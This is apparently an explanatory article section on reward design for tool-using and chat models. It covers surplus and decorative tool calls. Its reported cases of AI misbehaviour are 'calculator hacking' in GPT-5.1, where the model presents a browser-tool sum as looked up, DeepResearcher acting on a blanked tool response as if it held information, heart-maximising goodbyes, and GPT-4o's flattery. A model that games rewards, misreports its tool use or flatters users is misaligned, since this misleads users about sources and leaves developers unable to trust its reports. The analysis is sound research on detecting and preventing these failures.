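$$P_{\text{tool}} - P_{\text{no tool}} > \frac{\lambda}{R}\,\Delta C$$

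When the reward depends only on the answer, $\lambda$ is zero, and a gain of one correct answer in ten thousand justifies a call. This explains why nearly useless calls survive, but not why completely useless ones would multiply. The likely reason for that is the training method, a variant of GRPO. If solutions with calls succeed more often, training also reinforces the superfluous calls they contain.

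The other proposed cause is a "knowledge epistemic illusion", the team's term for models underestimating what they can do without tools. The team let each model attempt every problem 1,024 times without tools, grouped the problems by success rate, and counted calls when tools were available. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls even on problems it had solved without tools in more than 90 per cent of attempts. The team then paired answers to the same problem, one with at most one call and one with many, and trained the models to prefer the one with fewer calls. This cut calls by 82.8 per cent in ReTool-32B, whose accuracy rose by 3 points, and by 22.7 per cent in Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy rose by 1 point.

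"Illusion" may be too strong a word. The counts show that the number of calls doesn't track ability, but a habit of calling the interpreter, learned in earlier training, would produce the same counts.

The team also argues that needless calls do harm. On easy school problems, access to tools lowered accuracy by 3 to 14 points on average, depending on the group of models. Part of that drop probably comes from how the team chose the easy problems. It picked problems that a model had solved in at least four of eight attempts without tools. Some will have passed by luck, so a second set of eight attempts without tools would also have scored lower.

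### Getting a model to try a tool

Rewarding only answers can also have the opposite result. In *R1-Searcher*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-8B always replied without searching when they rewarded only its answers from the start of training.

One reason to reward tool calls is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in the model's own samples. If a model searches in 1 per cent of its answers, a group of five answers contains no search 95 per cent of the time, and comparing the answers in that group then gives no information about searching. Another reason is that a model that makes bad queries gets worse results with search than without, so training can remove the habit before the model has learned to search well. *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum* (2026) points out that a model may at first avoid a tool for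 enlarging part of an image because using it lowers the reward.

Song and colleagues therefore trained the model in two stages. In the first, on 350 questions, it earned 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for writing in the correct format, whether or not its answer was right. Additional searches earned no extra reward. In the second stage, on 8,148 questions, they dropped the search bonus and rewarded the answer's F1 score against the stored answer, with a penalty of 2 for a wrong format.

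The resulting models did well. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require several facts, a model judge accepted 75 per cent of the answers from the version based on Qwen-2.5-7B. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 51 per cent with GPT-4o-mini. On Musique, a similar set that was not used in training, the lead was only 31 per cent to 30 per cent.

These scores measure the whole procedure, and Song and colleagues give no scores for the same training without its first stage. The direct evidence for the bonus is the Llama model that stopped searching. Not every model needs a bonus, since models trained with Search-R1, which Jayadas and colleagues treat as the standard recipe for search agents, learned to search with a reward for exact matches alone.

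The early bonus does not seem to have caused lasting overuse of search. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) reports 2.2 to 2.6 searches per question for R1-Searcher on several test sets and 3.1 to 3.7 for Search-R1, which was trained without a bonus. The two systems differ in other ways, so the lower number can't be attributed to the bonus. But the result does show that a model can search moderately after an early flat bonus is removed.

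A developer can also let the bonus fade by itself. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) trained a model to work on images with operations such as zooming in, and paid for such operations only while they were rare. With the settings that *VerlTool* (2025) gives for this method, an answer that uses an image operation earns

$$0.5 \times \max(0.3 - s,\ 0)$$

where $s$ is the share of answers to the same question that use one. If a tenth of the answers do so, the bonus is 0.1. At three tenths it is zero, and a small charge applies to operations beyond the first. Because the bonus reaches zero, GRPO cannot magnify it as it would a small permanent one.

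*DeepDiver* (2025) used a stricter condition. A correct answer that involved searching earned an extra point only if every attempt without search had failed on that question. The extra point therefore depends on some evidence that the question requires a search. Once the model searches on every attempt, there are no attempts without search left to compare, so every correct answer earns the extra point. If correctness is scored as 0 or 1, this doubles all the rewards in the group, and GRPO's division cancels the doubling.

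Rewarding each further call is riskier. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes ReZero, a system that encourages repeated searching, as giving a reward of $\gamma^{k-1}$ for the $k$-th retry as long as the format is valid. With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the retries earn 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the total stays below 2 however many there are. This limits how much a model can gain from needless retries, but each one still adds to the reward.

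Some developers reward the quality of tool calls rather than their number. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases the reward for zooming on how well the chosen part of the image overlaps with the part that contains the answer. This requires images with the correct areas marked. Developers can also introduce a tool through supervised training on worked examples, which on its own did better than reinforcement learning alone in the chemistry experiments. Song and colleagues' model also searched more and scored higher when they included harder questions, without any reward for searching.

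### Charging for extra calls

Once a model uses its tools, the developer may want to penalize unnecessary calls. This is straightforward if the training data include the number of calls each task needs. Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025), in *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters to write calls in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They began with mild penalties, and the models added redundant calls because those still earned a small reward.

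The final reward gives 0.125 for valid JSON, up to 0.375 for the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments. If the model makes more calls than expected, the last two parts are multiplied by $g/n$, where $g$ is the number of calls expected and $n$ is the number made. With eighteen calls where three would do, a perfect score of 1 falls to 0.27. If $h$ of the calls are right, the multiplication turns recall into precision, since $h/g \times g/n = h/n$. This is stricter than F1. A model with two right calls out of three should add a fourth only if that call has more than a two in three chance of being right.

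The formula must apply only when the model makes too many calls. If it also applied to too few, a model that made one correct call on a task needing three would get a factor of 3, which would raise its reward for a third of the work to the full 1.0.

With this training, the larger Qwen model's accuracy on 1,000 test queries rose from 6 to 71 per cent, and Llama 3.2 3B's rose from 1 to 22 per cent. Paprunia and colleagues do not report how much the penalty contributed. Much of the gain may have come from the rule that a response with any text around the JSON scores zero.

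A strict penalty on extra calls also penalizes useful retries. The chemistry models learned to repeat a failed call with the error corrected, but F1 counts the failed attempt as an extra call because the list contains only calls that worked. *Synthesize and Reward* leaves room for retries by penalizing only calls beyond one and a half times the number needed, so a task that needs four calls can use six without penalty.

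For most questions nobody has listed the needed calls. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, estimate the number from the model's own answers. Their method, Optimal Tool Calls (OTC), takes the smallest number of calls $n$ that has led to a correct answer to the question so far. In the GRPO version, they then multiply the reward for a correct answer with $m$ calls by a factor, which simplifies to

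$$\sin\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right) \quad \text{for } n > 0$$

The factor is 1 when $m = n$. If one call has been enough before, the factor is 0.87 for two calls and 0.59 for four. A similar curve applies to questions that the model has answered without any calls. A wrong answer gets zero reward, no matter how few calls the model made. When the team added the two rewards instead of multiplying them, the model raised its score by making fewer calls without answering correctly.

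With a penalty on tool calls, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, went from 3.28 to 1.04 searches per question on the Natural Questions test, while its accuracy stayed at 45 per cent. So the redundancy that Zeng and colleagues found with a Python interpreter also exists with search engines. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 40 to 36 per cent with PPO but rose from 40 to 44 per cent with GRPO. Wang and colleagues had also changed the prompt to tell the model to search only when necessary, which may account for some of the reduction in searches.

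One summary measure is "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. It is a poor guide by itself. In one mathematics test, a small model's accuracy fell from 23.3 to 20 per cent while its productivity rose by 72 per cent. A model that almost never used its tools could have very high productivity and low accuracy.

Later tests of OTC disagree. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains a model to check scientific claims against figures, added an OTC term, and calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim while accuracy rose by 4 to 5 points on two tests. *AdaTIR* (2026) tested OTC on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with at most one call per question and found losses, including a 14.2 per cent drop in exact matches. Its own method, which accounts for the difficulty of the question, made 44.4 per cent fewer calls on the 2024 AIME than a model trained without a penalty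 for calls and scored 6.6 points higher, or about two of the 30 problems. The OTC code was not public, so *AdaTIR* compared its method with a version of OTC that it had rebuilt itself. Still, small models look more vulnerable in both sets of results, perhaps because they contain less knowledge and need the tools more.

The method's weakness is its estimate of how many tool calls a question needs. According to *CARE-PO* (2026), this estimate drifts as the policy changes. A lucky guess can also distort it. Suppose a model once guesses correctly, without searching, that the composer of *The Magic Flute* died in Vienna. Wang and colleagues keep the lowest number of calls that led to a correct answer at any point in training, so the estimate for this question is now zero. With their settings for search, a correct answer based on two searches earns only 0.71 from then on, even though the searches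 make it reliable.

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma in choosing the size of a penalty on tool calls. A large penalty suppresses calls that the model needs, while a small one has almost no effect because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which comes mostly from the differences between right and wrong answers. The second problem arises only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When a group's answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO magnifies a small penalty just as it does a small bonus.

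The solution is to calculate two advantages. One compares all answers on correctness. The other, the efficiency advantage, compares only the correct answers with each other, using a reward of $1/(T+1)$ for $T$ calls. If three correct answers used zero, one and three calls, their rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their efficiency advantages are +1.34, −0.27 and −1.07. Wrong answers get no efficiency advantage, and neither does a correct answer if it is the only one. The model therefore learns mostly from correctness early in training, when few answers are right.

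With this method the rate of tool use on image questions fell from 98 to 2 per cent, and accuracy rose. Given so steep a fall, few of the questions can have needed a tool, so they are a poor test of whether the model still calls one when it has to. *R²* (2026) also compares the number of calls only among correct answers, but divides the differences by the maximum number of calls instead of their spread, so that a small difference stays small. It used 12 per cent fewer calls than ordinary GRPO, at similar accuracy.

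### Too few calls

If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and each tool call subtracts 0.05, then a call is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 5 percentage points. A developer can base the penalty on real costs. If a search costs 0.2 cents and a correct answer is worth 10 cents, the penalty should be 0.02. A penalty of 0.05 would discourage searches that raise the chance of a correct answer by 3 or 4 percentage points, even though those searches are worth more than they cost.

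Penalising tool calls in wrong answers as well does more damage than this calculation suggests. Suppose all five answers to a hard question are wrong, and only some of them involved searching. The penalty gives the answers produced without searching the highest scores, and GRPO pushes the model strongly towards them, however small the penalty. The model most needs to learn to search on these questions, but the penalty trains it to answer without searching. Limiting the penalty to correct answers, as Zeng et al., Wang et al. and Yan et al. all do, removes this effect.

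A reward that includes precision can also leave a model making too few calls. The chemistry team trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with an F1 reward and no supervised stage. Its precision was 93 per cent, but it made only 77 per cent of the needed calls, up from 74 per cent before training. The F1 reward did little to fix this existing shortage, and under F1 a doubtful call often lowers the expected reward. When supervised training came first, the same model made 95 per cent of the needed calls.

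The same model can call tools too often on some problems and too rarely on others. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B made an average of 2.2 calls on problems it could solve without help, but often made none on problems it solved less than one time in five. The average across all problems would look moderate and hide both errors, but a developer can see them by counting calls separately for questions the model can and can't answer without tools. The reward can also differ between tasks that need tools and tasks that don't. *Synthesize and Reward* includes tasks that need no tool, on which the model earns 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any. Its other tasks still reward the calls they require.

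## Tool calls made for show

An agent can make exactly as many tool calls as a question needs and still ignore what they return. For example, a model may have learned before reinforcement learning that the composer of *The Magic Flute* died in Vienna. When asked where he died, it runs one search, receives five passages, answers "Vienna" and earns the full reward. It would have given the same answer if the passages had been about gardening. One search is reasonable for this question, so capping or penalising the number of calls would change nothing.

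*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines tool-call hacking as a policy earning high rewards by writing valid calls and correct answers, while its reasoning does not causally depend on what the tools return. One can test for this dependence by changing the returned content in a way that matters. If neither the reasoning nor the answer changes, the call was for show.

The definition covers tools that retrieve information, such as search engines and document collections, but not calculators or code. Ma and colleagues reason that a wrong number or a crashed program is usually visible in the answer, while a retrieved passage affects the answer only if the model uses it. This distinction is slightly oversimplified, since Zeng and colleagues found models calling a Python interpreter on problems they could solve without it.

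### Why ordinary rewards allow it

Developers of research agents commonly combine two scores:

$$R = \lambda R_{\text{format}} + (1-\lambda) R_{\text{answer}}$$

The first score checks that the model wrote its reasoning and calls in the agreed format. The second compares the final answer with the stored one. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two scores, neither of which checks what the search returned.

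Nothing in the reward formula grows with the number of calls, so Ma and colleagues go too far in concluding that such rewards mainly reward the act of calling tools. Calls made for show probably have the same explanation as surplus calls, which is that the formula doesn't penalise them and training reinforces them along with the rest of a successful answer.

Ma and colleagues' main example is DeepResearcher, an agent that other researchers had trained on the open web with rewards only for format and answers. They retrained it from scratch with a larger set of tools, as DeepResearcher+. The retrained agent used web search for 94.6 per cent of its tool calls and the browser, which opens the pages a search finds, for only 3.2 per cent. This narrow tool use is weak evidence of hacking, because search results include short extracts that often contain the answer.

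In a second test, which comes closer to the definition, the team replaced the text of a tool's response with the single word "content" and left its structure intact. DeepResearcher continued as if it had found the information, and planned its next check. The team shows one such step and describes the pattern as consistent across questions, but does not report how often it occurred.

### Paying for evidence

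Proof-of-Use is a method for making the reward depend on evidence. Each passage a tool returns has an identifier. After each tool response, the model must begin its reasoning with a "yes" or "no" verdict on whether the response helped. If the verdict is yes, it must also list the identifiers of the passages it relies on. Three scores are based on these verdicts and identifiers.

The citation score is +1 for a step if the tags are valid, the verdict and the list agree, and the cited passages exist. Otherwise it is −1. The program averages this score over all steps that follow a tool response, and a model that answers without using a tool gets 0.

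Next, the program tests whether the verdict depends on the evidence. It picks one step with a valid citation and records the probability $q$ that the model gave to "yes". If the verdict was yes, it replaces the cited passages with text on another topic and computes the new probability $q'$. The score is $q - q'$, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 scores 0.7 and no change scores 0. If the verdict was no, the program replaces one passage with a relevant-looking text written by a language model, and the score is $q' - q$.

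The last score concerns the answer and has two parts. A model judge rates how well the cited passages support the answer, and a judge also rates whether the answer agrees with the stored one:

$$R_a = \alpha R_{\text{support}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{correct}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa(\tau-\bar c)}}$$

Here $\bar c$ is a running average of correctness, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply the weight shifts. For illustration, if $\kappa = 10$ and $\tau = 0.5$, support has a weight of 0.88 when the model gets 30 per cent of answers right and 0.12 when it gets 70 per cent right. The team gives support more weight at first because correct answers are rare early in training.

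The final reward is the mean of the three scores, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Training uses GRPO with eight answers per question.

### What the tests found

The team started from Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They first trained it with supervised learning on worked examples that GPT-5 had written in the required format, keeping only examples with valid citations and three to ten steps. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. They tested it on 512 questions from each of six datasets and all 125 from a seventh, Bamboogle.

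The baselines included retrieval without reinforcement learning, Search-R1, R1-Searcher and the original DeepResearcher. The closest baselines were DeepResearcher+, which had the same tools as the new agent, and a version of the new agent that had only the supervised training. The table gives the percentage of answers that a model judge accepted, followed by F1.

| Question set | Supervised only, judge | DeepResearcher+, judge | Proof-of-Use, judge | DeepResearcher+, F1 | Proof-of-Use, F1 |
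|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.5 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 50.3 | 54.9 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 41.9 | 67.4 | 78.0 | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Natural Questions | 56.0 | 58.7 | 67.2 | 37.9 | 45.5 |
| TriviaQA | 60.6 | 82.1 | 89.6 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| MuSiQue | 12.4 | 26.5 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Bamboogle | 35.2 | 70.4 | 74.6 | 68.9 | 69.5 |
| PopQA | 41.4 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 51.1 | 55.7 |

A three-point gap on 512 questions can easily be chance, but seven gaps in the same direction are hard to explain by chance. The advantage over DeepResearcher+ averages about 7 points when scored by the judge and under 5 when scored by F1. F1 is the stricter comparison because the reward included a judge's assessment of correctness.

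Proof-of-Use has a higher judge score than every baseline on all the datasets, but it has the highest F1 on only four. Search-R1 has a higher F1 on HotpotQA, as does the original DeepResearcher on TriviaQA and Bamboogle. The paper nonetheless claims clear improvements in both measures on every dataset outside the training data.

The agent also performed better with unfamiliar tools. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, Proof-of-Use scored 45.6 with a specialist search tool that it had never used in training. Adding a deliberately irrelevant tool lowered its score to 43.9 and lowered DeepResearcher's from 38.9 to 31.8.

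The comparisons do not show which part of the method helped. Supervised training alone did worse than DeepResearcher+ on every set, so GPT-5's examples cannot explain the gains by themselves. But no baseline combined those examples with ordinary format and answer rewards. Removing the support score made training unstable and often made it collapse. Testing the verdict at two steps instead of one gave better results. These findings suggest that both scores matter.

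Answers can improve without depending on the evidence an agent retrieves. A direct test of that dependence would alter the search results for many questions and count how often the final answer changes. The case for reduced hacking rests instead on accuracy, more even use of tools, and the step with the blanked response, where the new agent gave the verdict "no" and turned to another tool.

### What the new reward still allows

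The examples below use the formulas to calculate what different kinds of behaviour earn. They set $\alpha$ at 0.5 and assume that a verdict that responds to the evidence earns 0.7.

| Behaviour | Citation | Verdict test | Answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from memory, no search | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Wrong, after one search marked unhelpful | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Correct from memory, citing an irrelevant passage | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
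| Correct from memory, citing a passage that fits | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Correct because of the passage | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.90 |

The last two rows have the same reward. The verdict test measures whether the model notices that a passage is off topic, but the model can notice this and still answer from memory. The support score measures whether the answer agrees with the cited passage, which it will whenever the remembered answer is right and the search returns a suitable page.

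That may be less of a failure than the definition implies. A reader who gets a correct answer and a page that confirms it is well served, wherever the model got the answer. The problem is more serious when the page contradicts the model's memory. If the model cites such a page but keeps its own answer, the support score falls, but the verdict test does not cover this case. After a "yes" verdict, the program swaps in text on another topic rather than a relevant passage with a different answer. After a "no", it inserts relevant text that may be false, but checks only whether the verdict changes, not whether the answer does.

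The first two rows are more worrying. For every value of $\alpha$, a correct answer without a search gets a lower reward than a wrong answer after a search that did nothing. The reward therefore includes a bonus for calling a tool at least once, much like the early bonus in *R1-Searcher*, except that it never ends. This suits a product in which every answer must have a source, but in other products it would teach the model to search for things it already knows.

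The verdict test also favours extreme confidence, because if a model honestly gives "yes" a probability of 0.6, that probability can fall by at most 0.6 when the passages change. When the verdict is no, the model gets more reward by accepting the inserted text, which only has to look relevant and may be false. The test therefore rewards trust in plausible writing, which search agents often find on the open web.

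Later researchers have applied the approach to other tools. Unlike *Proof-of-Use*, which dealt with text, *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) concerns agents that work with images. It criticises earlier training methods because they check whether an agent completes its task but don't specify what evidence each call should supply.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

A related failure reached the public in ChatGPT. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had performed a search. A user might ask for 17 per cent of 2,340, for instance. The model enters the sum in the browser tool, gets 397.8, and presents the number as if it had looked it up. (The sum is invented, since the paper describes the behaviour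 only in general terms.)

The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, which OpenAI deployed in November 2025. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across four releases of the GPT-5 series. They say an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found the behaviour before release. Their grader still flagged it in about 35 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4.

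OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour under another name, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", and classes it as deceptive. The card does not explain the name, but one guess is that if a model has to cite pages after a search but not after a sum, doing a sum in the browser tool would count as web use without requiring citations.

Williams and colleagues call the behaviour a new form of reward hacking, which implies that training somehow rewarded it, but neither their paper nor the card identifies the cause. A reward for opening the web tool, with no check on what the model did there, would be enough to produce the behaviour. Neither document states whether GPT-5.1's training included such a reward.

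They also omit how the score was computed, how large it was relative to the reward for a correct answer, and what share of training questions it applied to. Another developer would need these details to avoid the mistake. The score might have counted browser calls, checked for at least one, or come from a model judge that read the response.

### From waste to a false account

In calculator hacking, a model makes a browser call it does not need for a sum, then misdescribes the call in its response. A bonus for browser calls would explain the unnecessary call but not the misdescription, because the model would get the same bonus whether or not it described its work truthfully.

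The description matters once it affects the score. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and a model judge that reads only the final response adds 0.1 if the response appears to be based on web research. Five answers to the sum are all correct, but two present the number as something found online and earn 1.1, while three present it as a calculation and earn 1.0. GRPO magnifies this gap, as it does any small bonus when all the answers are right. On this question, training therefore favours the false description as strongly as it would otherwise favour the truth.

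A model can also describe its tool calls falsely without being rewarded for the description. In earlier training, most browser calls may have come before text that reports findings, and a model that learned this sequence could write the same kind of text after using the browser only to do a sum. Removing the bonus for browser calls might then also remove the false descriptions. If a judge had been rewarding the descriptions, the developer would have to give it the log of calls to check them against.

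OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. By this definition, calculator hacking is deceptive even when the number is correct. The harm is that the user believes the number came from a source. It similarly misleads a developer who treats browser calls as a sign of well-researched answers, because the log contains a browser call and the response describes a search.

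The same card reports that OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts and measured whether GPT-5.2 Thinking answered anyway. It did so more often than earlier models, and OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts with strict instructions such as "Only output an integer". A model that follows this instruction cannot report that the image is missing. A reward that requires evidence of a search has the same defect if it gives no credit for reporting that the search was unnecessary or found nothing. Proof-of-Use avoids this at each step by giving a well-formed "no" the full citation score.

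The single case of GPT-5.1 shows that a widely used model can make a pointless tool call and give a false account of it. It cannot show that a reward for tool use caused the false account, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of two models that differed only in that reward. The count of cases also depends on a model grader, which read each response together with the model's reasoning.

DeepResearcher offers some independent support for the explanation but also complicates it. The agent described information that was not in a blanked tool response, although its training had included no bonus for searching. Format and answer rewards alone may therefore be enough to produce this behaviour, since neither depends on whether the agent describes the response accurately. The agent trained with Proof-of-Use correctly reported that the response was blank, but it had also seen GPT-5's worked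 examples in the new format, so those examples, rather than the reward, may explain the result.

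## Rewarding use, reactions and speed of spread

A company that runs a chatbot already records how many messages people send, whether they come back the next day, and which answers they mark with a heart. As a reward, this data has one advantage over a count of the model's tool calls, which is that it usually reflects something a person did. But the person is seldom grading the answer. Someone who asks the same question three times because the first two answers were bad still adds three requests to the log.

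The table lists usage signals in rough order, starting with the one closest to quality. The order depends on whether people have to look at the answer before they produce the signal, and on how many other things can produce the signal.

| Signal | Why it may follow quality | What else raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Work the user keeps, such as an edit to a program | The user accepted it and may have tested it | Faults that nobody has noticed yet |
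| Likes, hearts, thumbs-up | They are a reaction to one particular answer | Flattery, a cheerful tone, a friendly goodbye |
| Return visits | People tend to drop a useless tool | Habit, loneliness, reminders, no alternative |
| Shares | A reader thought the text worth passing on | Outrage, jokes, a famous author |
| Speed of spread | As for shares | The hour of posting, a large first audience, an unchecked claim |
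| Conversation length | Interested people keep talking | Confusion, or help that comes in instalments |
| Requests sent to the model | People use what works | Failed answers, automatic retries, a low price |

The order might need to be different for another product. A long conversation is close to what the developer of an entertainment chatbot wants, but in a chatbot that helps with tax forms it is more likely a sign of trouble.

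### When failure brings more requests

Take a user who keeps asking until the answer is right, but gives up after one failure in five. If each answer is right with probability $p$ and the chance of giving up after a failure is $q$, the expected number of requests per problem is

$$\frac{1}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}$$

A model that is right half the time gets 1.67 requests per problem, and a model that is right nine times in ten gets 1.09. A reward for requests per problem would therefore be more than 50 per cent higher for the worse model.

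Over a longer period the ranking reverses. If users keep bringing new problems until they give up, and then never return, each sends $1/((1-p)q)$ requests in total, which is 10 for the worse model and 50 for the better one. So the number of requests can be a decent measure of quality over a customer's whole time with a product, but a terrible one over an afternoon. Training favours short-term counts because the reward has to arrive soon and be tied to a particular answer.

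Raw request totals from an API can also rise without any change in the answers. A customer's program may automatically resend every failed request, and a price cut can double the traffic. The live experiments below all used a narrower measure than request volume.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, tested conversation length as a reward signal on Chai Research's app, where people chat with invented characters. They labelled each past reply by whether the user wrote back, and trained a small reward model to predict the label. The 6-billion-parameter chatbot then used best-of-n sampling, writing four candidate replies at every turn and showing the user the one with the highest score.

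The app also has a button for requesting a different reply. A second reward model predicted whether the user would keep the reply instead of requesting another, and a third predicted whether the user would both keep the reply and write back. Each version of the chatbot went to a separate group of new users for thirty days, and the table compares these groups with users whose chatbot had no reward model.

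| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user writes back | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest increase in return visits. The gap between 12 and 25 per cent is probably real, since the retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points. One possible reason is that users may send another message because a reply was odd or ended with a question, whereas users who ask for a replacement reply are plainly complaining.

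Even on an entertainment app, then, conversation length is a rather poor proxy for whether people come back. It also depends on things that have nothing to do with the text. When the team added an artificial delay of one second to each reply, conversations became 3 per cent shorter, and with two seconds they became 6 per cent shorter. (The paper went out with a few results still marked "X%", though not these.)

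Explicit ratings were less useful than one might expect. About 84 per cent of the rated messages had the full four stars, and the useful information was in the bad ratings. A reward model that predicted ratings of three stars or more lengthened conversations by 9.8 per cent, while one that predicted four-star ratings lengthened them by only 1.2 per cent, which is within the margin of error.

All of this is mild optimisation. Picking the best of four replies gives a KL divergence of 0.64, and many proxies still look good at that distance.

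### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained the model itself on heart reactions. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can give a reply a heart, which they do for about one message in a thousand. The team chose hearts over thumbs because hearts correlated most strongly with return visits. When the share of replies to which a new user gave hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher. For thumbs-up the figure was 5 per cent. These are correlations, and contented users may both react more and return more.

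A reward model learned to predict hearts from a million examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained on hearts, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate at which real users gave hearts.

The team then trained three versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. For all three, they gave a helpfulness reward a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward a weight of 0.3, but they varied the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

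| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies with "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users tend to give a heart reaction as they leave, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to have a heart. The model learned to say goodbye, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. In one conversation a user typed gibberish several times, and the most heavily trained version said goodbye each time. This is a clear case of causal Goodhart, because the end of a pleasant chat leads to both the heart and the goodbye, and saying goodbye earlier does not make the chat more pleasant.

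The heaviest weight brought 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages and about 2,080 more messages with "bye". Goodbyes cannot explain all the extra hearts, because the tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. The smaller gain of 9.7 per cent is uncertain, with a confidence interval from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

The fault was in treating hearts as a measure of a good answer, so a more accurate predictor of hearts would not have fixed it. The reward model correctly predicted that hearts would go up, but it was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also sometimes penalised the model for properly refusing a request, since people rarely give hearts to refusals.

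Part of the problem may be how Meta combined the rewards. Each reward applied to its own set of prompts, so on the prompts where the model was scored for predicted hearts, no helpfulness score penalised a pointless goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high. That would probably have prevented the gibberish conversation, but it would do less about answers that are both helpful and flattering.

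OpenAI had a more public failure of this kind in April 2025, with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. In early May, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI did not publish a comparison with and without the ratings reward, so how much it contributed is unknown. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem, because the users who liked the flattery were also the ones giving the approval.

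### Likes and spread on social media

A like on a public post is a weaker sign of quality than a heart on a private answer, because it depends on who wrote the post and when. Yu, Li and Xu (2024) faced this problem in *PopALM*, which used likes on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, to train models that predict the most popular replies to news. They trained a reward model to predict which of two replies to the same post had more likes. They then trained the policy with PPO, using a reward that added the reward model's score to half of the word overlap with replies that had actually been popular.

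To reduce the noise, they kept only the third of the generated replies with the highest reward. This assumes that the low scores are the unreliable ones. But if the reward model has attributed likes to a phrase when they came from the author's fame, it will score replies containing that phrase too high, and the filter will keep them.

Human raters rated replies to 100 posts on a five-point scale. For likely popularity, they gave the untrained model 1.75, a version that had only imitated popular replies 2.11, and the final model 2.89. For informativeness, the scores were 2.12, 1.65 and 1.91. The whole drop in informativeness came from the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning with the likes reward recovered about half of it. The replies were not posted, so the popularity ratings could not be checked against actual likes.

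Imitation alone can raise predicted engagement considerably. *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse* (2025) compared a model fine-tuned on random comments with one fine-tuned on the most-liked comments. Their estimated engagement was 2.20 and 7.25 respectively, though these figures are again predictions, not likes from readers. The study describes the more extreme comments as richer in detail and rhetorical intensity. At Nextdoor, a network for neighbours, *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) used a reward model to score generated content by how much engagement it was likely to attract. *Designed to Spread* (2025) adapts text and images to their audience so that they spread further.

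Rewarding speed of spread also favours texts that are shown to more people. If 2 per cent of readers share each of two posts, and one is shown to 10,000 people and the other to 1,000, the first collects 200 shares and the second 20, although readers are equally likely to share either. Dividing shares by the number of viewers corrects for this, but not for the short period over which spread is measured. If a false claim takes a day to refute, a reward based on the first hour goes to the text that made the claim before the refutation appears, and a writer who spent that hour checking gets nothing.

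*Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models* (Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues, 2024) rewards the policy for engagement in a simulated social network, because data on real spread is slow and awkward to collect. The simulated network has a distribution of opinions, and researchers can swap in different models of how users engage. The policy therefore learns to write whatever spreads under the assumptions of the chosen engagement model. For instance, if simulated users pass on the posts closest to their own opinions, training will favour posts that match the network's opinions, whether or not they are true.

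### Moloch's Bargain

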